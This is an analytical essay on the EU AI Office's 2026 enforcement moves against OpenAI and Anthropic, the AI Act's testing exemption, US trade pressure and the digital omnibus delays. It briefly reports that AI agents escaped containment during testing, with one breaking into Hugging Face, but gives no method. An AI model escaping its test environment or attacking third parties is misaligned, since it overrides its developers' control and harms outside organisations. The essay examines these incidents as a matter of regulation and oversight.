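In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the AI Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations.

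On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules, but she named no companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These requests may have followed up on the August round, since later coverage dates them to October.

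Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. On 8 December the Czech site AI Founders still described the proceedings as in preparation. It expects the dispute to concern how the companies reported the incidents and controlled their agents, not the breaches themselves (*Brusel jde po OpenAI a Anthropicu*, 2026).

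There may be a legal reason for that focus. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, when developers' duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting them. What the companies did after 2 August would be a safer basis for a fine.

So far the inquiries have made the companies hand over documents, which is the shallowest kind of influence. If either company now contains its agents better, pressure from Brussels will be only one possible cause. On the day of Virkkunen's speech, the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A non-profit has also sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. Both companies also had reason to fix the problem without any regulator, because no company wants its models to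 attack third parties.

### Does the law reach testing?

The companies may not have broken the AI Act even if their precautions were poor, because the Act may not apply to testing. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, quotes Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. *Recital 25* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that the exemption includes work on products that a company intends to sell.

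Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and the Commission cannot extend the law to cover such escapes.

The opposite reading is based on the Act's duties. A developer may have to notify the Commission about a powerful model while still training it, which would make little sense if the Act applied only once the model was on sale. According to the legal service Lexis+, the Commission accepts in its guidance that several duties concern the development stage, such as documenting how a developer trained and tested a model.

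In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) points out that developers of the most capable models must manage systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. The Code of Practice also lets signatories continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, took a narrower position. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act became enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

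The Act's definitions fit this comparison badly. A provider puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either to a customer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU. OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face, and breaking into the platform was surely not the agent's intended purpose. Scannell calls the argument "a bit of a stretch".

A better argument for the Commission would be that the exemption only delays its scrutiny. It would have to leave a developer alone during testing, but once the model went on sale it could ask how the developer had managed the risks from the start. Both the exemption and the lifecycle duty would then have some effect. But this argument would not cover a model that the developer never sold in Europe. Both sides' readings are defensible, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide between them.

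European rules can affect development directly only if their duties apply before release. If the exemption covers everything up to that point, the AI Office can check that a developer has adequate test results by the launch date, but it cannot require safer conditions during the tests. If the duties apply earlier, the Office could demand stronger containment or closer supervision of agents while the developer is still building the model, and it could challenge a decision to continue training.

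Companies can use models internally for a long time before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. He thinks the Act should cover a system once a company regularly uses it internally, unless the company uses it only for scientific research, and that earlier experiments should stay exempt. That would narrow the gap but might still leave out the summer's tests. California's SB 53 avoids much of this argument because it explicitly covers risks from internal use.

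### Staff, skill and information

Before the AI Office's powers took effect, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe, or little more than one for each company that received a request in August. They must also read safety frameworks, follow incidents and prepare legal cases against companies that can afford as many lawyers as they want.

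The Scientific Panel adds expertise. Most members are academics, according to the European Commission, and they serve renewable two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter and know what it was meant to achieve. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

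Testing capacity is still limited. In July, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* announced a call to expand the EU's ability to evaluate models, with the aim of having the new capacity ready by 2027. Until then the Office can hire outside evaluators, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but it could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who learned to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them.

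Better evaluators with full access to a model could find out what it is able to do, but not whether engineers left a test environment poorly secured last summer. For that, the Office needs internal records and honest answers. It can challenge a weak account of an incident only if it knows the incident happened. The companies themselves disclosed the summer's incidents, and members of the Scientific Panel warned that many others may go unreported, Euronews found.

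Employees could fill part of this gap. The AI Office runs a secure channel where people who work with AI developers can report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But a worker in San Francisco who uses it would have to rely mainly on California's whistleblower protection, so the Office may depend partly on an American law for its best information.

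### American threats since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes, fines and rules that affect American technology companies. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the pressure from then until July 2026. Most of it concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks.

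The threats usually followed fines. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other restrictions.

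That December the Commission fined X €120 million. The Trade Representative's office then warned that American law allowed "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists SAP, DHL and Mistral AI among them. Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of AI models, so the threat extended to the industry Europe most wants to build up.

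In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). He also confirmed talks with the European Commission about the Digital Markets Act. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, set out how the United States could respond if those talks failed.

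On 23 July the Commission fined Google another €890 million under the same law. The next day Trump announced an investigation into European trade practices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported that he also accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers.

In late November the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The USTR (2026) based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not on the EU's digital rules. But the proposal gives the EU another reason to avoid a quarrel over AI while it tries to negotiate the tariff down.

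Despite the threats, the Commission fined X and Google after Trump's warning of September 2025. The threats may still have affected the size of the fines or the choice of cases, but outsiders can't observe whether they did. A fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response. EU companies sell hundreds of billions of euros of goods to the United States each year, so even one extra percentage point of tariffs would raise more than the largest possible fine on OpenAI, though American buyers would pay part of the tariff.

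The United States can also apply pressure in a way it couldn't during the 1998 dispute over 3G, because Europe now depends on American models. In June 2026, a US order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models because of security concerns, not anger at European regulation. China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026) quotes Virkkunen's response that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The US government could threaten to withhold models over European regulation too.

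The agent cases may be easier for Europe to defend than its earlier fines. Trump has said that foreign digital taxes and market rules "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" (quoted in ITIF, 2026). That charge is harder to sustain when an American regulator is asking the same two companies about safety incidents. Hugging Face also has customers and operations in many countries.

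### The digital omnibus

While this pressure was building, the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify several digital laws. The final regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started.

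| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

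The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of technical standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. Companies can plan around these dates, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

The new ban is the omnibus's main addition for developers. It covers systems that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make such images, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of these safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering outputs and limiting use. Developers can therefore again choose whether to change the model or only the product around it.

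The regulation's official reason for the delay is that standards and national authorities' preparations were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The postponed duties fit this explanation well, because companies needed the missing standards for high-risk systems, whereas frontier developers already had the Code of Practice. The standards had also missed two deadlines in 2025 before the Commission made its proposal.

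The EU could have kept its original dates despite the late standards, because the Commission could have written common specifications itself or issued guidance. The omnibus also loosened rules unrelated to standards, such as companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Legislators evidently wanted to lighten the burden on business more generally.

American pressure could have contributed to that. Trump's threat over the Google fine came less than three months before the proposal, and Crum had reported in August 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause partly because of pressure from Washington. Legislators would hardly have cited such pressure in the law, so the official explanation doesn't rule it out. But European companies and politicians were asking for relief too, and many of them would gain more from the high-risk delay than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

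The best evidence against American pressure as the main cause of the postponement is that the omnibus did not delay the duties on developers of the most capable models, which include notification, testing, incident reporting and security. These duties fall mostly on American companies, and the US government had objected to the Code that spells them out. If the US government had dictated the changes, it would surely have asked for relief from these duties first. The AI Office received its powers on schedule, and the omnibus expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Late standards and European demands for simpler rules therefore explain the postponement better, although American threats may have made it easier to agree on.
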